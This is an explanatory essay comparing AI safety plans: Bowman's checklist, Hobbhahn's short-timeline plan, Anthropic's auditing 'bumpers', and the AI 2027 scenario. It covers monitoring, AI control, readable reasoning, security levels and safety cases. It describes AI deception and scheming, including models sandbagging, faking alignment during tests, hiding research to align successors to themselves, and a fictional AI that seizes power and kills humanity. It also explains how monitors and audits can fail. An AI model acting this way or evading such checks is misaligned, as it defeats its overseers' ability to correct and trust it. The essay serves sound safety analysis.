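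He left the last chapter empty on purpose because he thought that by then events would move too fast for anyone to recover from a major error, and automated researchers would be better than people at whatever research remained. Governments would probably have taken over many of the decisions. If the company still had any to make, he thought its main aim should be to pass them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them.

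In the second chapter, AI can do a researcher's job, and people can still roughly follow how it succeeds. Its individual actions are usually unsurprising, though its total effect on the world may not be. Bowman warned that this period might end abruptly if AI-assisted research turned into an intelligence explosion.

### Staying near the frontier

The first goal on the list is to keep up with the most advanced AI. Bowman called this perhaps the top priority of the preparation period, subject to the limits of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. He reasoned that safety researchers need the best models to work on, and that Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute if it ran short of compute, botched a big training run or missed an important new method. He also hoped that a company near the front could show its rivals that strict safety was commercially possible.

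A safety-minded company near the frontier adds a competitor to the race and may push the others to go faster, an obvious drawback that Bowman did not discuss. Readers who think the race is the main danger will find the first goal hard to accept, whatever they think of the other eighteen.

### Good enough alignment, with safeguards around it

Bowman thought the first transformative AI needed to be very well aligned, but not perfectly. He thought the company could tolerate some risk because it would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it caused a global catastrophe. He put most weight on scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise work they cannot fully check themselves. One problem for these methods is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

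The solution also had to be cheap enough to use in a product. A company might manage with an AI research assistant that only its own staff could use, under constant expert supervision, but Bowman thought this would leave it in a very delicate position, because it would have to give up most of the good the assistant could do for other people and much of the income it needed to survive.

Because alignment might fail, he wanted safeguards outside the model that would hold even if it was trying to do serious harm. Automated monitors would read its output, people would check samples, and researchers would build deliberately misaligned models to see whether those models could get past both. The monitors would also have to compare conversations, because some misuse shows up only as a pattern across many of them. He thought this work might matter as much as alignment research during the first chapter,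 largely because progress is easier to measure.

### Evidence that a model is safe

Bowman did not expect anyone to be able to specify in advance which tests a model approaching human-level autonomy must pass to be considered safe. Anthropic would instead write a safety case, a report of the evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances. He wanted the company to keep a few draft safety cases at all times and to choose its research based on the gaps in them.

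He hoped that interpretability would provide some of the best evidence, and described it as one of Anthropic's distinctive bets. If it fell short, the company would rely on attempts to break its safeguards and on a range of smaller experiments. He also wanted a separate safety case for the tests themselves, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.

Tests take many attempts to get right, so Bowman wanted the company to develop them one level ahead. For example, strong tests for ASL-4 should already exist by the time a model needed ASL-3 protection. The tests should also give a warning before the danger arrives. Otherwise the company might train a model under moderate security and find out afterwards that it had needed much stronger security.

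Several other goals cover what Anthropic should do if it finds evidence of danger. It should turn early signs into simple demonstrations that policymakers can understand, and help strengthen outside defences such as the computer security of power grids and other critical infrastructure. It should also prepare to stop developing new models, or withdraw existing ones, without knowing when it could resume. In the worst case a pause could threaten the company's survival, and he thought the outcome might depend on its financial planning. He also wanted a small programme on the welfare of AI systems, because a company that waited until the question was urgent would be unlikely to find a defensible answer.

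### The LeCun test

Bowman proposed a test for responsible scaling policies. Suppose another leading AI company adopts Anthropic's policy as binding, but puts it in the hands of someone who thinks worries about AGI safety are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the company should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. He called this the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who has long dismissed such worries. Similarly, a firm that follows a common cybersecurity standard gets some protection even if it doesn't expect to be hacked.

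The test is demanding because a sceptic can interpret vague rules loosely. But Bowman also thought that overly strict rules might trigger a needless pause and damage the company's credibility, and that rules made too detailed too early might commit it to expensive busywork.

Even well-written rules need someone to judge whether they have been met. At Anthropic, the safety teams make the case for a model, other teams look for flaws in that case, and the board approves the biggest decisions. The imaginary company's board might be just as sceptical as the person running its policy. Bowman found it hard to see how Anthropic's policy could pass the test unless the company promised to defer to outside organisations so widely trusted that a developer who avoided them would look suspicious. He considered the need for such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not address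 directly.

### The missing middle

Bowman wrote that the company must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment by the end of the second chapter. Failing that, it must have solved a related problem such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown). Automated researchers would do most of this work, while people tried to understand enough of it to judge whether it had succeeded.

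Critics complained that this assumes the hard part will be solved. Bowman said what the automated researchers must achieve but named no line of research likely to achieve it. In the first chapter, the company builds AI that is aligned well enough to be useful but still carries some risk. In the second, that AI must help produce a perfect result. The list includes no way for the company to find out if the automated researchers are slightly untrustworthy, or merely wrong in ways that people cannot spot.

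In Bowman's defence, he had written a list of goals, not a method, and nobody else had a convincing method either. Researchers in the second chapter would also have an advantage over those of 2024, because they could study models much closer to the ones they needed to align. But they might not have that advantage for long. Bowman's transformative AI can already replace AI researchers, yet he assumed that for a period it would speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner's faster schedule had only about a year between AGI and superintelligence.

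Some critics also thought he left the strongest security too late. He wanted ASL-4 security for the first transformative AI, but defences against the most advanced states' top-priority attacks only during the second chapter. Yet he expected the weights of such a model to be among the most sought-after resources in history, and a state could try to steal them on the first day. He may have chosen this order because he thought ASL-4 was about the most that Anthropic could manage without heavily disrupting its research and products. Going further would probably mean disconnecting computers from outside networks and severely restricting what most researchers could do.

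Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a follow-up from 2025, supplied part of the missing method. It is named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic would train a model and then audit it in many largely independent ways, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found signs of misalignment, the researchers would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. In an early example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed the problem.

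The method works only if the warnings stop after a reasonable number of attempts, and if a model that sets off no warnings really is aligned. The second condition becomes less likely to hold with each attempt, because repeated retraining can select for a model that the audits fail to catch. Anthropic thought a full set of excellent audits might stay reliable through thousands of attempts, while two or three audits might fail after a handful. It did not expect the method to keep working on systems that reason much better than people do. So the method might give Bowman trustworthy researchers at the start of his second chapter, but it cannot check the superhuman systems at the end. Anthropic also gave up most of the certainty Bowman had hoped to get from interpretability, because it thought a deep understanding of alignment was unlikely to arrive in time.

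### Hobbhahn's timetable

Hobbhahn had a nearer date in mind. In *What's the short timeline plan?* he cited *The Checklist* and Karnofsky's essays of 2022 as examples of existing ideas, and called them insufficient for the stakes, though he accepted that neither writer had intended a full plan. He then gave his own median expectations for each year:

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected |
|---|---|
| 2024 | AI fairly reliably does machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, or two to four hours if its users work hard to get the best from it |
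| 2025 | Reliable at tasks of two to four hours; sometimes produces a modest research paper |
| 2026 | Reliable at eight-hour tasks; sometimes produces research good enough for a top conference |
| 2027 | Can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss |
| 2028 | Companies run 10,000 to a million automated researchers; AI can automate almost any knowledge job |
| 2029 | Much better robots; AI can do over 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 |
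| 2030 | Billions of superhuman AIs at work throughout society, including in politics and the armed forces |

Hobbhahn thought events could move even faster, with AI replacing a top researcher by the end of 2025 or in 2026. He had once thought there was about a 30% chance that companies would fail to make good use of extra compute while a model works on an answer. Because of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, he came to think this was unlikely to be an obstacle. He gave more weight to the argument that a hardware shortage might hold back self-improvement, but thought better software alone could plausibly be enough.

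His plan covers only the first part of this timetable. He thought alignment could plausibly advance a great deal around 2028, once companies had human-level AI trustworthy enough to work on it. The plan is about reaching that point without doing irreversible harm.

### Two things the company must achieve

Hobbhahn set two minimum goals, and expected a catastrophe by default if the company missed either.

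One part of Hobbhahn's plan is security of at least SL4 by the time AI can replace a top researcher. He wanted this security to prevent theft, keep the model from copying itself out of the company, and keep staff or intruders from secretly retraining it. It also had to protect the company's research secrets.

The other goal is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, should not be scheming successfully. Hobbhahn would have preferred an AI with no hidden aims, but the goal also allows for one that schemes, so long as the company detects the scheming or stops it from working. This standard is lower than the perfect alignment Bowman wanted by the end of his second chapter, and more realistic for 2027. It is enough only if the AI's research is still good, because an AI that cannot escape might do poor work on purpose, and the company would have to notice.

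Hobbhahn imagined one or a few AGI projects, almost certainly in the United States and under strong government and military protection. The public would have no access to the best models, which would work largely on safety. He also assumed, without defending it, that the company's leaders could be trusted to use these models for safety even when they could use them to pull further ahead. The recent breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team was a reason to doubt this.

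### Planning without a breakthrough

With only two or three years to go, Hobbhahn thought the plan should assume little luck. He assumed there would be no major breakthrough in interpretability or scalable oversight, so the company would have somewhat better versions of the tools that existed in 2024. He expected AGI to use the same basic design as existing models, with much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and thought its written reasoning might stop being readable.

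He was equally cautious about politics. He ruled out major treaties and laws and thought governments might at most make some voluntary promises compulsory and require outside audits. One commenter asked for a companion plan in which governments would take most of the actions.

Hobbhahn split the measures into two layers. He considered the first essential, and the second important but less urgent. He compared the whole plan to adding brakes to a car before anyone had thought about seat belts or airbags.

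### Layer 1: keep the reasoning readable

Hobbhahn thought the company's best piece of luck was that AI models did much of their reasoning in plain language. He wanted developers to agree to keep it that way, and to accept costs up to twice as high for ordinary uses and up to five times as high for high-stakes ones if that made the reasoning easier to understand. He also wanted them to put less effort into designs such as Meta's Coconut, in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read.

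This agreement would be under constant pressure. One commenter predicted that Coconut's approach would eventually perform much better than reasoning in words, and each improvement would mean giving up more performance to keep the reasoning readable. Hobbhahn admitted that a company that would accept no more than three months' delay might not accept a fivefold cost either.

Readable reasoning is useful only if it is also faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for what the model does. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell whether it was faithful. Hobbhahn agreed that common sense was not enough and suggested comparing a model's results with and without written reasoning, or changing a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changed too. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably reached it in some other way. He wanted hundreds of such tests, and he wanted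 to know whether training a model to write acceptable reasoning removes the bad reasoning or only hides it.

If heavy reinforcement learning led a model to invent its own language, he wanted the developer to tell others as soon as possible and researchers to try to decode it. The speaker in a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, called monitoring written reasoning promising but fragile, and was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss it in the reports they publish with new models.

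### Layer 1: watch the model

Hobbhahn wanted the main defence to be close monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, as long as the reasoning stayed readable. Monitors would look for attempts to reduce oversight or gain resources and access. They would also compare separate conversations, because a model that pursues the same goal in many of them may have an aim of its own.

He suggested two kinds of monitor that need little computation. A smaller, faster model could check everything a larger one writes, as Google's Gemini Flash might do for Gemini. Or a probe, a very simple classifier, could detect signs of trouble in the larger model's internal activity. A company could run thousands of probes at once with almost no extra computation. A commenter pointed out that the smaller model might add almost none either. Companies can already speed up a large model by using a small one to predict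 its next words, and they could train that same small model to flag scheming at the same time.

The idea is simple, but carrying it out takes work, including building good sets of examples and setting each alarm to catch the real cases without too many false alarms. Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard, and that every AI company should have a full team working on it. He would have started with the agents doing research inside the company, where a scheming model could do the most damage, and left ordinary chatbots for later.

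If the model's reasoning became unreadable, the main defence would be AI control. He wanted companies to test it on their most advanced agents in realistic research work, assuming the worst about the model's aims.

### Layer 1: understand scheming, and test for it

Hobbhahn wanted researchers to find out when and why models start to scheme. He proposed examining 100 million real responses, especially from agents, and counting how often something like scheming appears, which would be simple for any company with enough customers. He also proposed studying what happens when developers punish a model every time they catch it scheming. The model may scheme less, or it may just get better at hiding it, and the two look the same from outside.

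He also wanted companies to decide beforehand how they would respond to the evidence. Some findings might call for no action, others for retraining the model, and others for discarding it. Much of the plan depends on these decisions, because detecting a problem with tests and monitors is of little help if the company has already decided to carry on. A commenter objected that companies in a race might keep using a powerful model even after catching it scheming.

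Evaluations would show whether the monitors and controls worked, and Hobbhahn guessed that they would take at least as much effort to build as the safeguards themselves. Most existing tests measured what a model could do, and he wanted many more that measured what it tended to do, including traps that give a model an apparent chance to seize power unobserved. He also wanted ways to estimate how close a test had come to a model's full ability, since a weak result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Some results would also need to be turned into demonstrations, because a rigorous paper may not persuade politicians.

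### Layer 1: secure the weights

For security, Hobbhahn started from RAND's report and asked experts for something better suited to a short timetable. He also proposed that a company's security team get each new model about three months before the public does, so that the team could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

One commenter thought SL4 was too weak, because an AI that can replace top researchers would obviously be a top priority for a leading state's hackers, and only SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations. The objection is sound, though Hobbhahn wrote "SL4 or higher" and doubted there was time for all of SL5.

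A colleague of Hobbhahn's at Apollo Research was no more hopeful in *Implications of the AI security gap*, from the same month, which put the leading companies at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5. The author also expected strict security to slow safety research greatly, because the most promising work for a short timetable needs wide access to the best models. Researchers would have to wait for permission to run experiments and might not be able to take large results out of the secure network. The security required by Hobbhahn's first layer would therefore hinder the monitoring and control research that the layer also requires.

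The same author still thought every level was worth reaching, because a company that cannot keep out the most capable states can keep out criminals and terrorists, and a state that steals a model will probably try to stop it from spreading further. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading companies had roughly completed SL2 and were working towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. A detailed standard for SL5 came only in May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

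### Is all of layer 1 necessary?

Hobbhahn had written that any plan without these measures would very likely end in catastrophe. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, liked the plan but thought this was far too pessimistic. He thought that if a company kept its AI's reasoning readable and faithful, and monitored it, this would very likely be enough to stop the first AI to speed up research from scheming successfully, even with no other form of control as a second line of defence. He could also imagine a good outcome without SL4 security, even if only by luck. He thought each measure was worth having because it reduced the risk, even if it was not indispensable.

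Hobbhahn replied that this was fair. He said a more accurate claim would be that going without these measures "clearly exceeds the risk threshold" he was willing to take, and that this threshold was much lower than certain catastrophe.

Shah's point matters most to a company that cannot do everything. A list of measures that are all essential doesn't help it decide which to drop when time runs out. If each measure instead lowers the risk by some amount, the company can compare them and focus its effort where it lowers the risk most. Hobbhahn did not have the numbers for that comparison. He wanted a better version of the plan to state how much risk the company would accept and how much each measure would remove. He also suggested experiments to find out whether different monitors fail on the same cases, since several safeguards that all miss the same thing are little better than one.

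### Layer 2: alignment training and basic research

Hobbhahn thought that training with human and AI feedback had worked better than he would have expected in 2020, and in one respect too well. In experiments by Anthropic, Redwood Research and his own group, models had learned to be helpful and harmless so thoroughly that they would sometimes scheme to protect those values. He wanted training that kept models open to correction and free of long-term goals of their own.

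He suspected that a company might need different training for its internal models. A public chatbot has to resist users who try to talk it into something harmful, but training it to resist people may also make it harder to correct. A model that only trusted staff can use may not need that training.

One commenter thought the plan should have said much more about alignment. He argued that control works only until it fails, and that an AI able to solve new problems might start to reconsider what its goals imply. He proposed training models above all to follow instructions, instead of trying to give them ethical rules of their own. That might make them easier to correct, but he recognised that it would also make a stolen model more dangerous.

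Hobbhahn put basic research in the second layer because he was planning for transformative AI around 2027. He guessed that none of the existing methods deserved much confidence on its own. A company that relied on a breakthrough that never came would have neglected the simpler defences and have nothing to fall back on. Bowman, who set no particular year, could risk relying more on interpretability.

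Hobbhahn wanted more of this research aimed at the problems a company would face in 2027. He suggested using the best available interpretability tools to build a monitor for bad behaviour in a leading model, even if researchers did not yet fully understand the tools. He also suggested that perhaps people should run fewer experiments and instead write a hundred detailed project proposals for automated researchers to carry out. He had not thought this through, and people who stop running experiments may get worse at judging the ones that AI runs for them.

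### Layer 2: openness and safety culture

Hobbhahn wanted companies to explain their plans for human-level AI, first to their own decision-makers. He thought the staff should know if the leaders would accept much more risk than most of them would. Companies should then explain the plans to outside experts, under confidentiality agreements if necessary, because outsiders have different knowledge and incentives. He thought companies also had a moral duty to give the public a detailed account, but he expected worries about publicity to prevent it.

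He preferred that companies test models throughout training, not only at the end, because a capable model might try to escape before safety work had begun. He thought companies should use new AI abilities for safety first, for example to strengthen their computer security. He also suggested that a company with reliable automated researchers might dismiss its least trustworthy employees and give their compute to the rest, since it would need less human labour by then and the integrity of its staff would matter more.

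He did not expect this culture to develop in time. He thought the part most worth saving was an agreement among the leaders about what evidence would make them pause, together with a real effort to look for that evidence. The rest of the staff would face tight restrictions, which they would probably dislike, because the company could not assume that they would all make good decisions.

### What each plan keeps and drops

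| | *The Checklist* | *What's the short timeline plan?* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | A place near the frontier; good enough alignment; outside safeguards; interpretability; ASL-4 security; independent judges | Readable reasoning; monitoring; AI control; study of scheming; evaluations; SL4 security |
| Demotes | Alignment of superhuman AI and defence against top-priority state attacks, both left until transformative AI exists | Alignment training; basic research; published plans; safety culture |
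| Omits | A way to slow the race; a method for aligning superhuman AI | Major treaties and laws; any delay over three months; AI welfare; defences outside the company |

Both plans also leave out what happens once a rival builds equivalent AI. A commenter raised this with Hobbhahn, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. A careful company might use its first automated researchers to solve alignment and still have only weeks before someone less careful caught up. Another commenter proposed that companies build nothing vastly more capable than people, and use the AI they had to help governments enforce that limit on everyone.

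## April 2025: the safety measures in AI 2027

Bowman and Hobbhahn wrote about what an AI company should do if transformative AI was close. On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, their best guess at what a company would do. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain tries many of the measures on Hobbhahn's list. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain keeps using a model that its safety team no longer trusts.

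Kokotajlo had written an earlier, shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he put millions of dollars of shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit that later interviewed him. Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was a student at Harvard.

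### How they wrote it

AI 2027 went through many drafts. For each one, the authors started from the present, wrote down what would probably happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over. They also ran about 25 war games. In a typical game, ten people played the American president, the Chinese leadership, the heads of OpenBrain and a rival company, the NATO allies, the public and the AIs. Whoever played the AIs decided whether the AIs were misaligned. More than 100 people commented on the work. Separate supplements give the underlying forecasts for compute, timelines, the speed of self-improvement, the goals AIs might develop, and security.

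This method produces an unusually smooth story. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave his own views in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He pointed out that a chain of likely next steps leaves out the unlikely events that do happen, such as wars and scandals, and that these are more likely to delay AI than to speed it up.

The authors reached the race ending by following their step-by-step method. For the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, they assumed a tolerable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead to it. They do not recommend either ending as a course of action.

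### Nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence

AI 2027 describes the speed of research with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without help from AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes growth in compute, which AI 2027 treats as the other half of AI progress. Because compute keeps growing at its normal rate, a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve only about five times as fast. A high multiplier also uses up the available ideas sooner. If ordinary research would reach its limits after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would reach them in less than six weeks.

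| Date in the story | Model | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| August to September 2027 | Agent-4 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 in August, 50 in September |
| November 2027 (race ending) | Agent-5 | Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | Not given |
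| December 2027 (race ending) | Agent-5 | Superintelligence | Not given |

A superhuman coder can do the job of the best human coder on AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. This is close to what the AI Futures Project later called an automated coder. AI 2027 treats its dates up to 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and says the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

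In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028. The decision that separates human extinction from survival therefore delays superintelligence by only four months.

### What OpenBrain does before October 2027

OpenBrain starts taking security seriously too late. It has only SL2 protection in early 2026, and although it reaches SL3 by mid-year, China still steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Military and intelligence staff then join the security team. From May, everyone working on the models needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires some people sympathetic to AI safety for fear of leaks. The last Chinese spy keeps passing on research secrets until August, when the government wiretaps employees.

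In March 2027, OpenBrain stops making its models reason in English, which weakens oversight more than any other decision in the scenario. A model that writes out its reasoning can pass only about 17 bits of information to its next step with each token. With the new method, which AI 2027 calls neuralese, the model instead passes along thousands of numbers that people cannot read, carrying perhaps a thousand times as much information. Meta's Coconut, the design that Hobbhahn wanted companies to avoid, works in a similar way.

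AI 2027 judged that no leading company had put neuralese into its best models by April 2025, because it made training less efficient. It expected this form of reasoning, which people can't read directly, to become worthwhile around April 2027. It also said that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the whole story will be more hopeful. A reader who doubts that companies will give up readable reasoning therefore has good reason to doubt much of the rest of the story.

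In April OpenBrain tries to align Agent-3, following Leike and Sutskever's plan of 2023. Its checks include:

- asking Agent-3 the same question twice, with its memory wiped in between, and comparing the answers;
- training deliberately misaligned models to see whether the safety methods fix them;
- using probes to look for signs of plotting;
- having Agent-2 read Agent-3's output, which is far too long for people to read;
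- setting traps in which Agent-3 seems to be unobserved.

Agent-3 lies less as training goes on, but the team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Some of the models that were deliberately misaligned pretend to be aligned during tests and behave very differently afterwards, so the methods cannot fix the worst cases. People also need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. Most of the staff assume that the training has worked because they have no specific evidence against it, and OpenBrain then uses Agent-3 to align its successor.

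### The evidence against Agent-4

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking roughly fifty times as fast. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part was meant to make it honest, but except in a few areas where answers are easy to check, that part could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only as far as he has to.

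The safety team has three kinds of evidence. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. The probes show it thinking about deception and AI takeover more often than its work seems to require. And the experiments with deliberately misaligned models showed that if Agent-4 were scheming, the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove the scheming.

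The last point only shows that the company could have missed a problem, and the other two have innocent explanations. The probes give false alarms, and a model may do better or worse for reasons nobody understands. OpenBrain's less worried staff add that a misaligned model could do little harm on secure computers with Agent-3 watching it. But Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity and is much cleverer than Agent-3. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The leaders are interested, but DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, is only two months behind.

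In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House puts several officials on a new Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's leaders. The committee hears that stopping would lose America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme. The chief executive proposes a compromise: give Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

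The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the outcome. AI 2027 also calls it very plausible that a real company would never have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no vote.

### The race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American government officials. Agent-5 and an equally misaligned Chinese AI encourage an arms race, which gives them robots and factories. In 2029 they end the race with a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. People live in great comfort until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons because they are in its way.

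### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

The slowdown starts cautiously, because many people at OpenBrain still want to race. The company keeps Agent-4 running but locks the memory that its copies share. Half a million copies now have to message one another in English on Slack. They can no longer coordinate easily, and weaker models can read everything they write. Many copies have to invent new lies to support old ones. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain already had lie detectors but had ignored them because they gave so many false alarms.

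OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten people in the secret project had at least a year's experience of aligning superhuman AI, so the new researchers multiply its expertise by five. They also make groupthink less likely. The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and isolate them so they can't coordinate their answers. They ask each version the same detailed questions about its work on interpretability, and the versions contradict one another.

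The team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved the problem of understanding how neural networks think. It has hidden its discoveries so that it can align the next model to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models such as Agent-3. AI 2027 adds in a side note that most people would have been convinced by much less.

The company could have kept the copies apart, or hired outsiders, months earlier without giving up its best model. Both measures depend on Agent-4 being only somewhat superhuman, since the researchers have to notice that its explanations make no sense. The same interrogation would probably not work on Agent-5.

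### Safer-1: misaligned but readable

With more researchers, OpenBrain can try dozens of approaches at once. It gives the most resources to faithful chain of thought, which means making the model reason in English and not training that reasoning to look good. The result is Safer-1, which has the same basic training as Agent-2 but doesn't use neuralese. Paraphrasing software rewords its reasoning to disrupt any messages hidden in it, and on large tasks separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

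This slows OpenBrain down. Agent-4 had reached a multiplier of 70, while Safer-1 reaches only about 20. Safer-1 is also still misaligned, because its training rewards have barely changed. But people can read its reasoning, so they would notice any serious plotting. Being able to monitor it this way meets Hobbhahn's minimum requirement on scheming.

AI 2027 says in a footnote that OpenBrain trains Safer-1 with Agent-4's help, because people can barely keep up with the research without it. This is hard to reconcile with the main story, in which the company has already shut Agent-4 down. It also means that OpenBrain builds its safer model partly with the help of a model it has just caught deceiving it.

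### From Safer-2 to Safer-4

Safer-1 is useful partly because it shows the researchers how their training goes wrong. They try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts, compare them with the written principles it should follow, and change the method. After producing many misaligned models, they arrive at Safer-2 in January 2028. It is aligned, its thoughts are still readable, and it is about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October.

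AI 2027 lists some techniques that might have gone into the new training. For part of the training, the company could hide from the model what and where it is, so that it has less opportunity to fake good behaviour. The company could also have AIs argue against each other to reward truthful answers, try to provoke misconduct, and devote perhaps 40% of its training compute to alignment instead of 1%. AI 2027 calls the list brief and incomplete, and the list does not explain why the training finally works, which is similar to a gap in Bowman's checklist.

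In February, Safer-3 goes back to an advanced design like Agent-4's. People can no longer follow its thoughts directly, but Safer-2 can, and the researchers trust Safer-2. Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200. Safer-4, which follows in April, is superintelligent.

| Model | Date | Can people read its reasoning? | Is it aligned? | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September to October 2027 | No | No | 50, rising to 70 |
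| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No | 20 |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes | About the same as Agent-4 in October |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Only with Safer-2's help | Researchers accept the evidence that it is | 200 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | Researchers disagree, but it turns out to be | Not given |

This plan repeats the Superalignment programme, in which each model helps to align the next. It improves on that programme by letting people read the thoughts of the first models in the chain, which gives them some grounds for trusting those models without relying on another AI. AIs still do most of the thinking and all of the coding. People read the reports, argue about them and decide whether to go on.

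MIRI's Max Harms agreed that avoiding neuralese and not training the models' reasoning were good steps, but he warned that once researchers start selecting models that seem safe, some of those selected may only have reasoning that looks safe. Anthropic's bumpers have the same weakness, but it matters more in AI 2027 because every later model depends on Safer-2.

By April people have largely lost the ability to check whether Safer-4 is safe. Almost a million AIs are doing research at forty times human speed, and AIs wrote most of the safety tests and most of the argument for its safety. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late. Some of its members beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The race faction made the same argument in October, but this time the models happen to be trustworthy.

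### One company with half the world's compute

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. It spends October building a model weaker than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain stays in the race because the American government gives it a large advantage in compute.

In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to carry out a plan the White House drew up in August. It shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70% in total, but the rest of the American compute is too scattered, too hard to secure or needed for other things. DeepCent has about 10%, a fifth of OpenBrain's share.

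This advantage is decisive because AIs now do all the research on both sides, so a clever human team can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150.

The merger goes smoothly because the other companies' leaders accept token payments and bring no lawsuits in return for a place in the new project. Aschenbrenner had predicted a similar joint venture. In the story, the merger means that a careful company no longer has to worry about a less careful American rival, a problem Bowman and Hobbhahn left open.

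The plan also gives a very small group great power. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and some of them daydream about taking over the world. Several rules make a takeover harder. The whole committee must approve any change to the models' principles, and the models must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI. Readable reasoning also helps, because the methods that expose a model's hidden aims also expose a hidden loyalty to one person.

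These rules protect the committee's members from one another but do little for anyone else. At the end of the story, most people are rich and safe, but the committee still controls the AIs, and the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that it mostly uses against real crime.

### A treaty that people cannot make

In August 2027, American diplomats start thinking about an arms-control treaty. They ask whether America and China could halt research if AIs went out of control, and how each country could check on the other. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But officials would rather extend America's lead, and they reject China's approaches.

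By December the case for a treaty is much stronger. The two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but China expects America to pull permanently ahead because it has more compute, and China is considering war. Diplomats discuss a pause, a single international research project, and an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Both countries have also worked on verification. The simplest method is to switch the chips off and send inspectors to make sure they stay off. Each side would assume the other had hidden some chips, but a secret cluster with 5% of the original compute could do research at only about 5% of the original speed. A less drastic method is to put a device on each chip that reports what the chip is doing, and to seal the chip and device in a tamper-resistant box that the two countries design and inspect together.

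AI 2027 treats politics as a bigger obstacle to an agreement than technology. In its scenario, neither government wants to look as though it is giving in, and neither believes its own engineers when they say the other could not cheat. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls.

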